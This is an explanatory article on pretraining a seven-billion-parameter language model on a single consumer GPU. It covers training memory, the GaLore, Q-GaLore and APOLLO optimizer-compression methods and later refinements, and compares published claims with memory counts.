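# Can a seven-billion-parameter language model be pretrained on one consumer GPU?

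## What fills a GPU's memory during training, and what was claimed

Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, starting from random numbers. It takes so much computation that companies use clusters of data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, chips that carry out thousands of arithmetic operations at once). In March 2024, researchers from Caltech, Meta, the University of Texas at Austin and Carnegie Mellon published GaLore, a method they said could pretrain a seven-billion-parameter model on a single gaming card with 24 GB of memory. Two follow-up methods lowered the figure to 16 GB and then to under 12 GB.

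The researchers tested all three methods on LLaMA 7B, the smallest of the LLaMA models Meta released in 2023. They used its architecture but started from random weights. The claims are about memory, so judging them takes some knowledge of what a GPU must store during training.

### One training step

A language model is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training repeats one step many times.

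A training step begins with a forward pass. The GPU runs a batch of text through the model's layers, mostly by multiplying matrices, and compares the model's predictions with the tokens that came next. This gives a single number, the loss, which is lower when the model gave the right tokens higher probability. In the backward pass, the GPU works from the last layer to the first and computes a gradient for every weight, which measures how strongly and in which direction a small change in that weight would move the loss. A procedure called the optimizer then updates the weights, adjusting them all in the direction that lowers the loss. In *GaLore*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a 7B model for 150,000 steps on 19.7 billion tokens of web text, or about 131,000 tokens per step.

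Fine-tuning uses the same step but starts from a finished model and needs much less text. Memory-saving methods for fine-tuning already existed. The best known, LoRA, freezes the model's weights and trains small add-on matrices instead, but it works badly when the model starts from random weights. When Zhao and colleagues pretrained a one-billion-parameter model with LoRA, it reached a perplexity of 19.21, compared with 15.56 for ordinary training. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. A value of 15 means the model is about as unsure as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens.) GaLore's novelty was saving memory in pretraining while still adjusting every weight.

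The amount of arithmetic in a training run follows a simple rule. In the forward pass each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. The backward pass costs about twice as much, because each layer has to compute the gradient for its own weights and also the signal it hands down to the layer below. That makes six operations per weight per token:

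training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers. Published counts fit the rule well. In *LLMQ*, which describes a software package for training on consumer cards, Schultheis and Alistarh (2025) count 39.2 billion operations in the main layers of a 7B model, 3.3 billion in the output layer and 0.6 billion in attention. The total, 43.1 billion, is six times 7.2 billion. For the 7B run in the GaLore paper, the rule gives about 8.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Shrinking the optimizer's memory does not lower this number, because the forward and backward passes stay the same.

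### Four things in memory

During a step the GPU's memory holds the weights, the gradients, the optimizer state and the activations.

The memory the weights need depends on their number format. A 32-bit number takes four bytes. Most language-model training now uses BF16, a 16-bit format that takes two bytes and covers the same range of magnitudes with only two or three significant digits. INT8 and INT4 are integer formats that take one byte and half a byte. They can represent only 256 and 16 levels, so software stores a scale factor with each group of numbers to map the levels onto real values. Seven billion weights take 28 GB in 32-bit numbers, 14 GB in BF16, 7 GB in INT8 and 3.5 GB in INT4. Coarse formats are especially awkward for training because a single update is often smaller than the gap between two neighbouring levels, so simple rounding would erase it.

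Each weight has a gradient, so in BF16 the gradients add another 14 GB if the GPU keeps all of them until the end of the backward pass.

The optimizer state is the largest item. Nearly everyone trains language models with Adam or its close variant AdamW, which keep two running averages for every weight. If G is the gradient at step t, W the weights and η the learning rate, then Adam computes

Mₜ = β₁Mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)Gₜ

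Vₜ = β₂Vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)Gₜ²

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η · Mₜ / (√Vₜ + ε)

where the squaring, the root and the division apply to each number separately, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. M is an average of recent gradients and V an average of their squares. With the usual settings, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, M mostly reflects the last ten steps or so and V the last thousand. The division gives each weight its own step size. A weight whose gradient is always 0.001 and a weight whose gradient is always 1 both end up with a ratio near 1, and so both move by about η. A weight whose gradient keeps changing sign has an M close to zero and hardly moves.

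This works well but uses a lot of memory. The two averages together take eight bytes per weight in 32-bit numbers and four in BF16, so a 7B model needs 28 GB for them even in BF16. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) subtracts the gradient directly and needs neither average, but Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *APOLLO*, the third method at issue, that Adam-style optimizers have proved better for this kind of network. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to keep Adam's behaviour while storing less.

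Activations are the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass needs. Their size depends on how many tokens the GPU processes at once, unlike that of the other three items. A claim that a model "fits" is therefore incomplete unless it gives the number of tokens per batch.

Zhao and colleagues estimated that ordinary BF16 training of LLaMA 7B needs at least 58 GB of memory, more than twice the capacity of a 24 GB card. Engineers already had ways to work around this limit. Model parallelism splits one model across several GPUs. Activation checkpointing stores only some activations and recomputes the rest, which requires extra arithmetic. Offloading moves some of the data to the computer's main memory, which is larger but which the GPU can reach only over a slow connection.

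### Consumer and data-centre GPUs

The card in GaLore's claim is Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card. The usual data-centre comparison is the H100. Schultheis and Alistarh set the two side by side, with prices as of late 2025:

| | H100 | RTX 4090 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 speed (trillion FLOP per second) | 989.4 | 165.2 | 6 |
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 24 | 3.3 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | 3.3 | 1 | 3.3 |
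| Connection to other GPUs (GB per second) | 900 (NVLink) | 64 (PCIe 4.0) | 14 |
| Power (watts) | 700 | 450 | 1.5 |
| Price | $30,000 | $2,000 | 15 |

The gaming card is one-sixth as fast on paper and costs one-fifteenth as much, so it offers about two and a half times as much arithmetic per dollar. Its weak points are memory and communication. Schultheis and Alistarh report that recent gaming cards cannot send data directly to one another and have to pass it through the host computer. This makes pooling the memory of several cards slow, which is a large part of why fitting a whole model onto one card is attractive.

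The price advantage has since shrunk. The RTX 5090, the 4090's successor, has 32 GB of memory and launched at $1,999. By mid-September 2026 the cheapest US listings had passed $5,000, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026). The smaller RTX 5080, with a list price of $999, reached $2,000 in October, according to Stockton's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000* (2026). TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reported that graphics card prices had risen 35% in three months. At $5,000, a card with the 4090's speed would do no more arithmetic per dollar than a $30,000 H100. The 5090 is somewhat faster than the 4090, and H100 prices may have moved too, so the 5090 probably still does somewhat more arithmetic per dollar.

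The lower-end RTX 5060 Ti has 16 GB of memory and about a third of the 4090's speed. Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop machine, has 128 GB shared between its processor and GPU. That is enough for a 7B model with no offloading, but the memory is slow, at 300 GB per second. In Schultheis and Alistarh's tests, the Spark trained a 7B model at little more than half the speed of a 4090, which has less than a fifth of the memory.

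### The claims in their own words

The abstract of *GaLore* (2024) reports "the feasibility of pre-training a 7B model on consumer GPUs with 24GB memory" without model parallelism, checkpointing or offloading. The method compresses each gradient matrix into a smaller one, so that Adam keeps averages only for the smaller matrix. The introduction to the first version, from March 2024, makes a slightly stronger claim, that "for the first time it is possible to train LLaMA 7B from scratch" on one such card. The version published at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, drops "for the first time" from that sentence but keeps it in the abstract.

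Both versions support the sentence by pointing to a chart of estimated memory use. The conference version also reports measured memory use of under 24 GB on a single device, and says that a card such as the RTX 4090 would have room. It does not describe a pretraining run on a 4090. All the experiments ran on A100s, the data-centre GPU that preceded the H100, and the 7B run used 64 of them. The paper also lists training across low-bandwidth consumer hardware as an open problem. The claim of "feasibility" is a reasonable but narrow inference from a memory figure.

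The code repository for Zhao and colleagues' *GaLore* includes a command for training the 7B model on one 24 GB GPU with a batch size of 16. The instructions list its memory use as 22.8 GB and describe it as "tested on NVIDIA RTX 4090", a consumer card. The command sets the run to 150,000 steps, but the instructions give no loss, perplexity or running time for such a run. The command also turns on activation checkpointing, one of the techniques the abstract says the method can do without. The paper says that checkpointing allows a much larger token batch, and its use here suggests that someone who wants to train on a 4090, and not only fit the model there, would choose to turn it on.

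Q-GaLore followed in July 2024, by some of the same researchers. It stores the weights in INT8 and the matrices that compress the gradients in INT4. The paper states that the method "facilitates" training LLaMA 7B from scratch on a single RTX 4060 Ti with 16 GB. The weights had to shrink because in BF16 they would fill 14 of the 16 GB before training began.

In December 2024, APOLLO claimed to need even less memory. Zhu and colleagues wrote that, "combined with quantization", it "for the first time enables the training of LLaMA-7B from scratch" on one GPU with less than 12 GB. Quantization here means that the weights are again in INT8, since BF16 weights alone would exceed 12 GB. The INT8 weights take 7 GB, leaving less than 5 GB for everything else, and APOLLO fits within that by cutting the optimizer state almost to nothing. Zhu and colleagues don't name a particular gaming card in the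 claim, and elsewhere in the paper they give the figure as 12 GB, not less than 12 GB.

These sentences use the words "feasibility", "possible", "facilitates" and "enables", and none of them says that anyone pretrained a model this way. Others soon made that claim. GaLore appeared on 5 March 2024, and three days later a post on an HP data-science forum carried the headline *Llama 7B #LLM trained on a single consumer-grade GPU* (2024), although the paper's abstract, reproduced below it, still had the word "feasibility". An undated article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, *Like LoRA, But for Pretraining*, says of the researchers, "They used this approach to pretrain a 7B parameter transformer", and names the RTX 4090 as the hardware. It reports that the model reached a perplexity of 14.65 after 19.7 billion tokens, but doesn't mention that this run used 64 A100s. Anyone who read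 only that article would conclude that a finished model nearly as good as the standard one had been trained on a gaming card.

Some retellings were accurate. Notes on a talk at a Brussels conference that summer, *July 7th, 2024, Open AGI Summit Brussels*, for example, describe the achievement as memory use below the 4090's limit. But on the project page, *GaLore*, first author Zhao now says the method makes it possible to train Llama 8B from scratch on a single 4090, although the largest model in the paper had seven billion parameters.

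### Three readings of the claim

Part of the confusion comes from the phrase "can pretrain a 7B model on one GPU", which has at least three meanings.

1. One training step fits in the card's memory.
2. A run of useful length finishes in a tolerable time.
3. The resulting model is as good as one trained in the ordinary way.

The three papers make the first claim about GPUs with little memory. A few minutes of training with a memory monitor running can settle it for a given number of tokens per batch.

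The second depends on speed and on what counts as useful. The GaLore paper's run used fewer than three tokens per weight, which is very few for a model that people are meant to use. Schultheis and Alistarh, whose software trains 7B models on gaming cards, intend it for small specialised models. They say that only large companies have the computing resources to train generalist ones.

The main evidence for the third is that training with GaLore gave a perplexity of 14.65, close to the 14.61 from an 8-bit version of Adam, in a single trial without tuning. But both models were trained on the 64-GPU cluster, so the comparison is evidence about the algorithm, and it applies to a gaming card only if one card can reproduce the cluster's settings.

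## How gradient projection and its successors shrink the optimizer

A gaming card would have to run the same algorithm that trained GaLore's 7B model on a cluster. The algorithm changes only the optimizer and treats each weight matrix separately. Each LLaMA layer has seven large matrices. Four are in the attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and three are in the feed-forward part, which processes each position on its own.

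### GaLore step by step

Suppose a weight matrix W has m rows and n columns, where m is the smaller number. Its gradient G has the same shape. In *GaLore*, each training step goes as follows.

1. The backward pass produces G.
2. Every T steps, the optimizer computes a singular value decomposition (SVD) of G. This writes G as a sum of simple pieces, each one a strength times a column vector times a row vector, with the strongest piece first. The first r column vectors, side by side, form the projector P, which has m rows and r columns. On all other steps the optimizer reuses the old P.
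3. It compresses the gradient: R = PᵀG, with r rows and n columns.
4. It runs Adam on R. The averages M and V now have the size of R, and they give N = M / (√V + ε).
5. It maps the result back to full size and scales it: αPN.
6. It updates all the weights: W ← W − η · αPN.

A matrix with more rows than columns gets the same treatment from the other side.

As an invented example, suppose the gradient of a 2 × 3 matrix has the rows (3, 6, 0) and (4, 8, 0). Every column is a multiple of u = (0.6, 0.8), so with r = 1 the projector is u and the compressed gradient is the single row (5, 10, 0). On the first step, Adam divides each nonzero number by its absolute value, which gives (1, 1, 0). Mapping back gives an update with the rows (0.6, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0.8, 0), whereas ordinary Adam would have given (1, 1, 0) in both rows. GaLore therefore differs from Adam even when the projection loses nothing,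 because it evens out step sizes in the compressed space rather than for each weight.

The projection usually loses part of the gradient. If a later gradient had only one non-zero column, (4, −3), that column would be perpendicular to u, so its projection would be zero and the gradient would add nothing to the update. GaLore therefore depends on r directions capturing most of what matters in G.

The paper offers a proof that gradients move towards low rank during training, but the main result covers a family of simplified networks that excludes transformers, the architecture LLaMA uses. For transformers, the proof covers one feed-forward matrix under strong assumptions, such as linear activation functions. The general bound is also loose, limiting one measure of effective rank to half the matrix dimension. The 7B run used a lower rank, a quarter of the matrix's shorter side, and the evidence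 for that choice is experimental.

Zhao and colleagues set T = 200 and α = 0.25. In tests on a 130-million-parameter model, refresh intervals between 50 and 1,000 steps made little difference, but much shorter or longer ones hurt performance. Refreshing too rarely leaves the optimizer working in directions that no longer matter, while refreshing too often disturbs the averages, because the algorithm carries M and V over unchanged when P changes, even though their rows then refer to new directions. V averages over about a thousand steps, so at T = 200 it blends values from roughly five different projectors.

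The rank r is the main control on memory. On the same small model, training at rank 128 for 80,000 steps gave a lower loss than training at rank 512 for 20,000 steps, so extra steps can make up for a low rank. That trade suits someone with computation to spare, which the owner of a single gaming card lacks.

### The storage formula

Ordinary Adam stores M and V at full size, which takes 2mn numbers on top of the mn weights. GaLore stores them with r rows instead of m, which takes 2nr numbers, plus mr for the projector. LoRA's two add-on matrices hold mr and nr numbers, and Adam keeps two averages for each of those numbers. GaLore needs no add-on matrices because it applies every update directly to W.

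The feed-forward matrices of LLaMA 7B measure 4,096 × 11,008, and the 7B run used r = 1,024. For one such matrix the counts are:

| | Weights | Optimizer state | State (millions) | Weights and state (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | mn | 2mn | 90.2 | 135.3 |
| LoRA | mn + mr + nr | 2mr + 2nr | 30.9 | 91.5 |
| GaLore | mn | mr + 2nr | 26.7 | 71.8 |

In BF16, at two bytes per number, the optimizer state falls from 180 MB to 53 MB, a saving of 70%. The same rank saves 62.5% on the attention matrices, which are 4,096 × 4,096. For the larger matrix, GaLore stops saving memory once r passes about 3,450, because the projector and the averages together then take up more memory than Adam's state.

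Compressing the longer side would reduce storage further, to nr + 2mr, or 19.7 million numbers. But 1,024 directions would then cover less than a tenth of that side's 11,008 dimensions, compared with a quarter of the shorter side's 4,096. Zhao and colleagues chose the shorter side as the better compromise between memory and performance.

The version of Adam in this comparison already saves memory by training entirely in BF16. In *Navigating LLM Valley*, a survey of optimizers, Ranganath (2026) counts up to 16 bytes per weight for a common training recipe: two for the weight, two for its gradient, four for a 32-bit master copy of the weight and four for each of Adam's two averages. The example matrix would take 721 MB under that recipe. Training entirely in BF16 halves this to 361 MB, before any projection.

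### Why the weights can still move in every direction

Between two refreshes, every update is P times another matrix, so the accumulated change has rank r at most. After a refresh, the next change lies in the directions of the new P. The weights become W₀ + ΔW₁ + ΔW₂ + …, and the total change can have a rank above r. Four periods whose projectors didn't overlap could cover all 4,096 dimensions, and a run of 150,000 steps has 750 periods. LoRA's add-on never exceeds rank r, however long training lasts. In practice, GaLore's successive projectors do overlap. *Q-GaLore* (Zhang, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2024) compared projectors taken every 250 steps while training a 130-million-parameter model. In some layers the projector settled early and hardly changed afterward, while in others it kept changing to the end. So although GaLore allows the weights to change in every direction, the weights in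 some layers probably change mostly in a few.

### 8-bit averages and per-layer updates

Projection reduces how many numbers Adam keeps, and 8-bit Adam, an older method from Dettmers and colleagues, reduces the size of each one. It stores M and V in one byte per number, with a scale factor for each block of numbers. At every step the software expands M and V to higher precision, updates them and converts them back to 8 bits. GaLore's 7B run used 8-bit Adam on the projected gradient and left the projector in 16 bits.

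Neither technique shrinks the gradient. GaLore needs all of G before it can compress it, and ordinary training finishes the backward pass before the optimizer starts, so the gradients of all the layers are in memory at once. Per-layer updating combines the two phases. The GPU computes the last layer's gradient and the signal for the layer below, updates the last layer's weights, frees the gradient, and repeats the process one layer down. It has to compute the signal before the update because the signal depends on the old weights. Only a small part of the model's gradients is then in memory at any moment.

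Per-layer updates matter at least as much as the projection. *GaLore* attributes 13.5 GB of the whole-model saving over 8-bit Adam to per-layer updates and 9.6 GB to the low-rank state. Per-layer updates also work with other optimizers, and Lv and colleagues had used them for fine-tuning in 2023.

Per-layer updating doesn't combine easily with gradient accumulation, which people with small GPUs often use to imitate a large batch. Gradient accumulation sums the gradients of several small batches before making one update, and the running sum needs the memory that per-layer updating frees. Gradient clipping, a common safeguard that shrinks unusually large gradients, has a similar problem when it uses the size of the whole model's gradient, which is available only at the end of the backward pass.

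### Q-GaLore: coarse weights and stochastic rounding

Q-GaLore stores weights in INT8, with a scale factor and an offset for each block of 256, and keeps activations and gradients in BF16. Training methods with low-precision weights usually keep a high-precision copy to accumulate small updates, so they use more memory than ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues keep no such copy, so each update has to be applied directly to the INT8 weights.

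Plain rounding would then lose most updates. Suppose the levels in a block lie 0.0005 apart, a weight sits at 0.0200, and each step should add 0.00005, a tenth of the gap. The new value, 0.02005, rounds back to 0.0200. After 100 such steps the weight should have reached 0.0250, but it is still 0.0200.

Stochastic rounding makes the choice random. Since 0.02005 lies a tenth of the way to the next level, the software rounds it up to 0.0205 with probability 0.1 and down to 0.0200 with probability 0.9. The expected value is

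0.1 × 0.0205 + 0.9 × 0.0200 = 0.02005

which is exactly the value that plain rounding lost. Over 100 steps the weight makes ten upward jumps on average and ends near 0.0250. The result is right on average but noisy, since the number of jumps typically varies by about three either way.

Zhang and colleagues trained small models with and without this step. Without it, final perplexity was 7.86 higher in a 60-million-parameter model and about 2 higher in two larger ones. During warm-up, the opening phase when the learning rate is still low, the gap was between 18.67 and 47.02. That fits the explanation, because smaller updates are more likely to round to zero.

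Storing the projector in INT4 shrinks it from 8.4 MB to 2.1 MB for the example matrix. This barely affected training in tests on a 130-million-parameter model, perhaps because the projector's directions only need to be roughly right.

A third change saves time but not memory. The software doubles a layer's refresh interval if its successive projectors stay similar enough over several refreshes. The threshold is lenient, a cosine similarity of 0.4, where 1 means identical. On the 130-million-parameter model, Q-GaLore performed about as well as GaLore while computing 36% as many SVDs.

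### APOLLO: full gradients, estimated step sizes

APOLLO starts from a different view of Adam. Dividing Adam's update for a weight by that weight's gradient gives a factor, so Adam amounts to plain gradient descent with a separate, constantly changing step size for every weight. Zhu and colleagues tested whether the step sizes need to be so fine-grained. They gave all the weights in one column of the matrix, which they call a channel, a shared factor:

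sⱼ = (length of Adam's update for column j) / (length of the gradient for column j)

A 130-million-parameter model trained this way did slightly better than one trained with AdamW, although its loss spiked early on. Limiting the update's growth in size to 1% per step removed the spike.

Sharing factors saves no memory by itself, because calculating them still takes the full M and V. The saving comes from a property of random projections, which roughly preserve the lengths of vectors. APOLLO fills a matrix P with random numbers, computes R = PG with r rows, runs Adam on R, and estimates each factor from the columns of R and of Adam's output. It then updates the weights with the full gradient, multiplying each column by its factor:

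W ← W − η · α · G · diag(s)

GaLore builds its update from the compressed matrix, so the update omits any part of the gradient that P misses. APOLLO takes only the n factors from the compressed matrix, and for those P can contain any directions as long as it preserves the lengths. APOLLO can therefore fill P with random numbers instead of computing an SVD. It doesn't have to store P either, because software can regenerate the same numbers from a seed, which changes every 200 steps.

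When Zhu and colleagues replaced GaLore's SVD with a random projection, GaLore no longer matched AdamW on models of up to 350 million parameters. APOLLO did about equally well with either projection. This supports the idea that GaLore, unlike APOLLO, depends on projecting onto the right directions.

The estimated factors are too small, at about √(r/n) of their true values, where n is the full dimension, 4,096. Adam's normalisation brings most entries to a similar size, so a column of r entries has a smaller norm than a column of 4,096, while the projected gradient keeps roughly its original norm. At r = 256, the rank in APOLLO's 7B run, the estimate is about a quarter of the true factor. Multiplying by a constant corrects this, and the constant can be included in the learning rate.

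APOLLO's optimizer state is 2nr + 2 numbers. The last two are the seed and the size of the last update, which the limiter uses. A variant, APOLLO-Mini, sets r = 1 and so stores only 2n + 2 numbers. One random direction is too little to estimate a separate factor for every column, so it uses a single factor for the whole matrix.

APOLLO loses the smoothing that M gives to the direction of Adam's updates. Its averages affect only the size of the update, and the direction comes from the current batch, apart from the rescaling of columns. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the added randomness may help the model generalise, but call their explanation preliminary. Their 7B runs used 512 sequences per update. Gradients from the small batches that fit on a single card are noisier, so the missing smoothing could matter more there.

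For the 4,096 × 11,008 matrix, the methods compare as follows, leaving out the small cost of scale factors:

| | Weights (MB) | Optimizer state (MB) | Total (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, BF16 | 90.2 | 180.4 | 270.5 |
| GaLore, BF16, r = 1,024 | 90.2 | 53.5 | 143.7 |
| GaLore with 8-bit Adam | 90.2 | 30.9 | 121.1 |
| Q-GaLore, r = 1,024 | 45.1 | 24.6 | 69.7 |
| APOLLO, BF16, r = 256 | 90.2 | 11.3 | 101.5 |
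| APOLLO-Mini, BF16 | 90.2 | 0.04 | 90.2 |
| APOLLO-Mini, INT8 weights | 45.1 | 0.04 | 45.1 |

All of them also need room for the gradient, another 90 MB in BF16, while they update this matrix.

### What designs of 2026 change

APOLLO-Mini leaves almost no optimizer memory to save. Three papers from 2026 return to methods that keep more of Adam's running averages. They change how those averages adapt, how rank is allocated, and how many bits each number takes.

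Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Momentum*, remove the projector. Their method, LoRA-Pre, stores each of Adam's averages as the product of two thin matrices, m × r and r × n, and adjusts both at every step. It rests on rewriting Adam's rule for M as

M ← M − (1 − β₁)(M − G)

which is a small step of gradient descent that pulls M towards the newest gradient. Applying the same goal to the two thin matrices gives simple update rules for them. V has to stay positive because Adam takes its square root, so LoRA-Pre fits a product to the size of the gradients and squares it. Since the thin matrices change at every step, the averages never have to wait 200 steps for new directions.

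LoRA-Pre's state is 2mr + 2nr numbers. At equal rank, that is more than GaLore's state, with 30.9 million numbers against 26.7 million for the example matrix, so LoRA-Pre saves memory only if it works at a lower rank. Wang and colleagues found that LoRA-Pre at rank 16 roughly matched GaLore at rank 128 in a 60-million-parameter model, and GaLore at rank 256 in a 130-million-parameter one. If an eighth of the rank were also enough at seven billion parameters, the example matrix would need 3.9 million numbers, about a seventh of GaLore's total. But the largest model they pretrained had one billion parameters, and for it they used the same rank as GaLore.

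GaLore gives all seven matrices in a layer the same rank. *MoARa* (Kim and Kwak, 2026) keeps the projector but redistributes rank among them. Kim and Kwak found that the query and key matrices, which determine how strongly positions in the text influence one another, tolerate a lower rank best, while the feed-forward matrix that maps 11,008 values back to 4,096 loses the most in projection. MoARa therefore halves the rank of the query and key matrices and doubles the rank of that feed-forward matrix.

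The total rank stays the same, but the memory rises because each unit of rank requires storing m + 2n numbers, which is 12,288 in a square attention matrix and 26,112 in a feed-forward one. The swap adds about 11% to a layer's optimizer state by that formula, close to the 12.0% that Kim and Kwak measured for the whole model. MoARa also splits each row of the gradient into blocks of B numbers, typically 32 to 128, and tracks the size of each block outside the projection. This adds m × n/B sizes per matrix, with their own optimizer state.

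Together the two changes raise the optimizer state of a 7B model by 17.4%, or 1,250 MiB, but the model reached standard GaLore's final perplexity in 94,000 steps instead of 150,000. On a single card, the saved steps could be well worth the extra memory if it fits. The 7B runs peaked at over 60 GB, however, far more than any gaming card has. The gains also depend on the underlying method. Moving rank helped all six methods Kim and Kwak tried, including Q-GaLore, but tracking block sizes did not help Q-GaLore.

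The third change is to the number of bytes per average. *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training* (Topollai and Choromanska, 2026) shows that the rounding problem in Q-GaLore's weights also affects Adam's averages. With β₂ = 0.999, each step moves V only a thousandth of the way towards the newest squared gradient. Suppose V is 1.0 in BF16, where the next lower value is about 0.996. If the gradient drops to zero, V should fall to 0.999, but that rounds back to 1.0. V stays at 1.0 however long the gradient remains at zero, so the weight keeps taking steps that are too small.

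Their model predicts that about 95% of updates to V leave it unchanged in BF16, as do nearly all updates in 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats. Measurements on models from 60 million to seven billion parameters came within three percentage points of the predictions. Stochastic rounding helps, but less at four bits. Topollai and Choromanska therefore also reset the averages to zero at regular intervals, about every 1,000 steps in BF16, 300 in 8-bit and 200 in 4-bit. Floating-point numbers lie closer together near zero, so for a while after a reset, small updates can again change the stored averages.

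Storing the averages in 4 bits keeps the same count of numbers, 2nr or 2mn, but cuts each one to half a byte. For the example matrix at r = 1,024, GaLore's two averages would take 11 MB, down from 45 MB in BF16. In a 100-million-parameter model, 4-bit averages with both remedies gave a loss of 3.160, against 3.199 with neither and 3.155 with 32-bit averages. The experiments used the full-size averages of AdamW and SOAP, another optimizer. GaLore's averages already change meaning every 200 steps, so the best reset interval for them may be different.

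## Memory for a seven-billion-parameter model: estimates and measurements

GaLore saves a smaller proportion of memory across a whole model than on a single matrix, because some matrices still use ordinary Adam and training also needs memory for gradients, activations and software. Most of these amounts can be calculated from LLaMA 7B's published dimensions, which provides a check on the published memory figures.

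### Weights and optimizer state

LLaMA 7B has 32 layers. The four attention matrices and three feed-forward matrices in each layer hold 202.4 million weights, so the layers hold 6.48 billion. Outside the layers, the embedding matrix turns each incoming token into a vector of 4,096 numbers, and the output matrix turns the final vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so each of these two matrices holds 131 million weights. With some small normalisation vectors, the total is 6.74 billion weights, or 13.5 GB in BF16. The usual figure of 14 GB comes from rounding the model up to seven billion weights.

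*GaLore* projects the gradients of the attention and feed-forward matrices only. If the embedding and output matrices get ordinary 8-bit Adam, the optimizer state at r = 1,024 comes to 5.6 GB:

| | Numbers (billions) | Bytes each | GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages of projected gradients | 3.24 | 1 | 3.2 |
| Projectors | 0.94 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Averages for embedding and output matrices | 0.52 | 1 | 0.5 |
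| Total | 4.70 | | 5.6 |

The projectors make up a fifth of the stored numbers but a third of the memory, because they stay in 16 bits. This is why Q-GaLore compresses them to INT4, where they take up 0.5 GB.

Published figures for this state are a little lower. Zhu and colleagues list 4.9 GB for 8-bit GaLore, and the percentages in *GaLore* imply 5.1 GB. Leaving the embedding and output matrices out of the count also gives 5.1 GB, so the published estimate may have omitted them.

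The embedding and output matrices matter more for APOLLO. Zhu and colleagues list an optimizer state of 1.6 GB for APOLLO at rank 256 and 0.0 GB for APOLLO-Mini. The storage formula gives 1.6 GB for the seven matrices per layer, summed across all layers, so the listed figure includes nothing for the embedding and output matrices. If those two use ordinary Adam in BF16, they add 1.0 GB to both figures and would make up nearly all of APOLLO-Mini's optimizer state.

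Small mismatches also arise because "gigabyte" has two meanings. In the counts here it means a billion bytes, but monitoring tools and memory makers often use it for 2³⁰ bytes, which is 7% more. A 24 GB card therefore holds 25.8 billion bytes. Papers rarely specify which unit they use, so published totals may differ by a gigabyte or two for this reason alone.

### The whole model

The next table adds gradients and activations for a batch of 256 tokens, without activation checkpointing. GaLore, Q-GaLore and APOLLO-Mini use per-layer updates, so only the largest gradient, that of the embedding or output matrix, takes up memory. Figures are in GB, and some rows are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

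| | Weights | Gradients | Optimizer state | Activations | Counted total | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, BF16 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 27.0 | 1.3 | 55.2 | 58 to 60 |
| 8-bit Adam | 13.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 1.3 | 41.8 | 46.5 |
| 8-bit GaLore | 13.5 | 0.3 | 5.6 | 1.3 | 20.7 | 22.0 |
| Q-GaLore | 6.7 | 0.3 | 4.2 | 1.3 | 12.6 | 15 |
| APOLLO-Mini, INT8 weights | 6.7 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 9.4 | 12 |

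The 58 GB for BF16 Adam consists of 14 GB for weights, 42 GB for gradients and optimizer state, and 2 GB for activations. Slides from MLSys, a conference on machine-learning systems, split the 42 GB into 28 GB for Adam's averages and 14 GB for gradients. *GaLore* reports that 8-bit GaLore needs 37.9 GB less than BF16 Adam and 24.5 GB less than 8-bit Adam, from which the figures of 60 GB for BF16 Adam and 46.5 GB for 8-bit Adam follow.

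Every published total is higher than the count because the count leaves out memory used by the software itself. The difference is 1.3 GB for 8-bit GaLore and 4.7 GB for the two versions of Adam. Both versions of Adam update all the weights together at the end of the backward pass, so they may need more temporary memory.

With projection and per-layer updates, the weights take up about two-thirds of the memory still needed. An optimizer that needed no state would reduce GaLore's 22.0 GB to 16.4 GB, a very tight fit on a 16 GB card even at a token batch of 256. Q-GaLore and the quantized APOLLO-Mini therefore shrink the weights too.

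Many published memory figures cover only part of what a training run uses. For a 7B model, *GaLore* lists 18 GB for 8-bit GaLore and 26 GB for 8-bit Adam, but these are estimates that count only weights and optimizer state. GaLore's measured total is 4 GB higher. The total for 8-bit Adam is about 20 GB higher, because its estimate also leaves out gradients. GaLore's full saving is therefore about 24 GB, three times the 8 GB difference between the estimates.

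Zhang and colleagues give 15 GB for Q-GaLore alongside the same 18 GB and 26 GB. If the Q-GaLore figure, like the other two, covered only weights and state, it should be about 11 GB. Either the 15 GB includes activations and other items, or the implementation stores some things in higher precision than the method needs. A 15 GB total would fit within the claimed 16 GB, but 15 GB for weights and state alone would leave almost no room for anything else.

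### How activations and logits grow

Because activations grow with every token, they decide how large a batch fits into the space that the weights and optimizer state leave free.

For each token, a LLaMA layer must store about eight vectors of 4,096 numbers: the inputs to the two normalisation steps, the normalised inputs to the attention and feed-forward parts, the query, key and value vectors, and the attention output. The feed-forward part adds about four vectors of 11,008 numbers. In BF16, these vectors take 154 KB per token per layer, or 4.9 MB across 32 layers. Less memory-efficient software stores extra copies, some of them as 32-bit numbers.

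The output matrix produces logits, which also take up memory. At each position in the text, there is one logit for each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Training software commonly computes the logits in BF16, makes a 32-bit copy to calculate the loss, and then needs a 32-bit gradient for each logit. Together these take ten bytes per logit, or about 0.3 MB per position.

Together this makes about 5.2 MB per token:

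| Tokens on the GPU | Without checkpointing (GB) | With checkpointing (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| 500 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| 2,048 | 10.7 | 1.2 |
| 4,096 | 21.4 | 2.4 |

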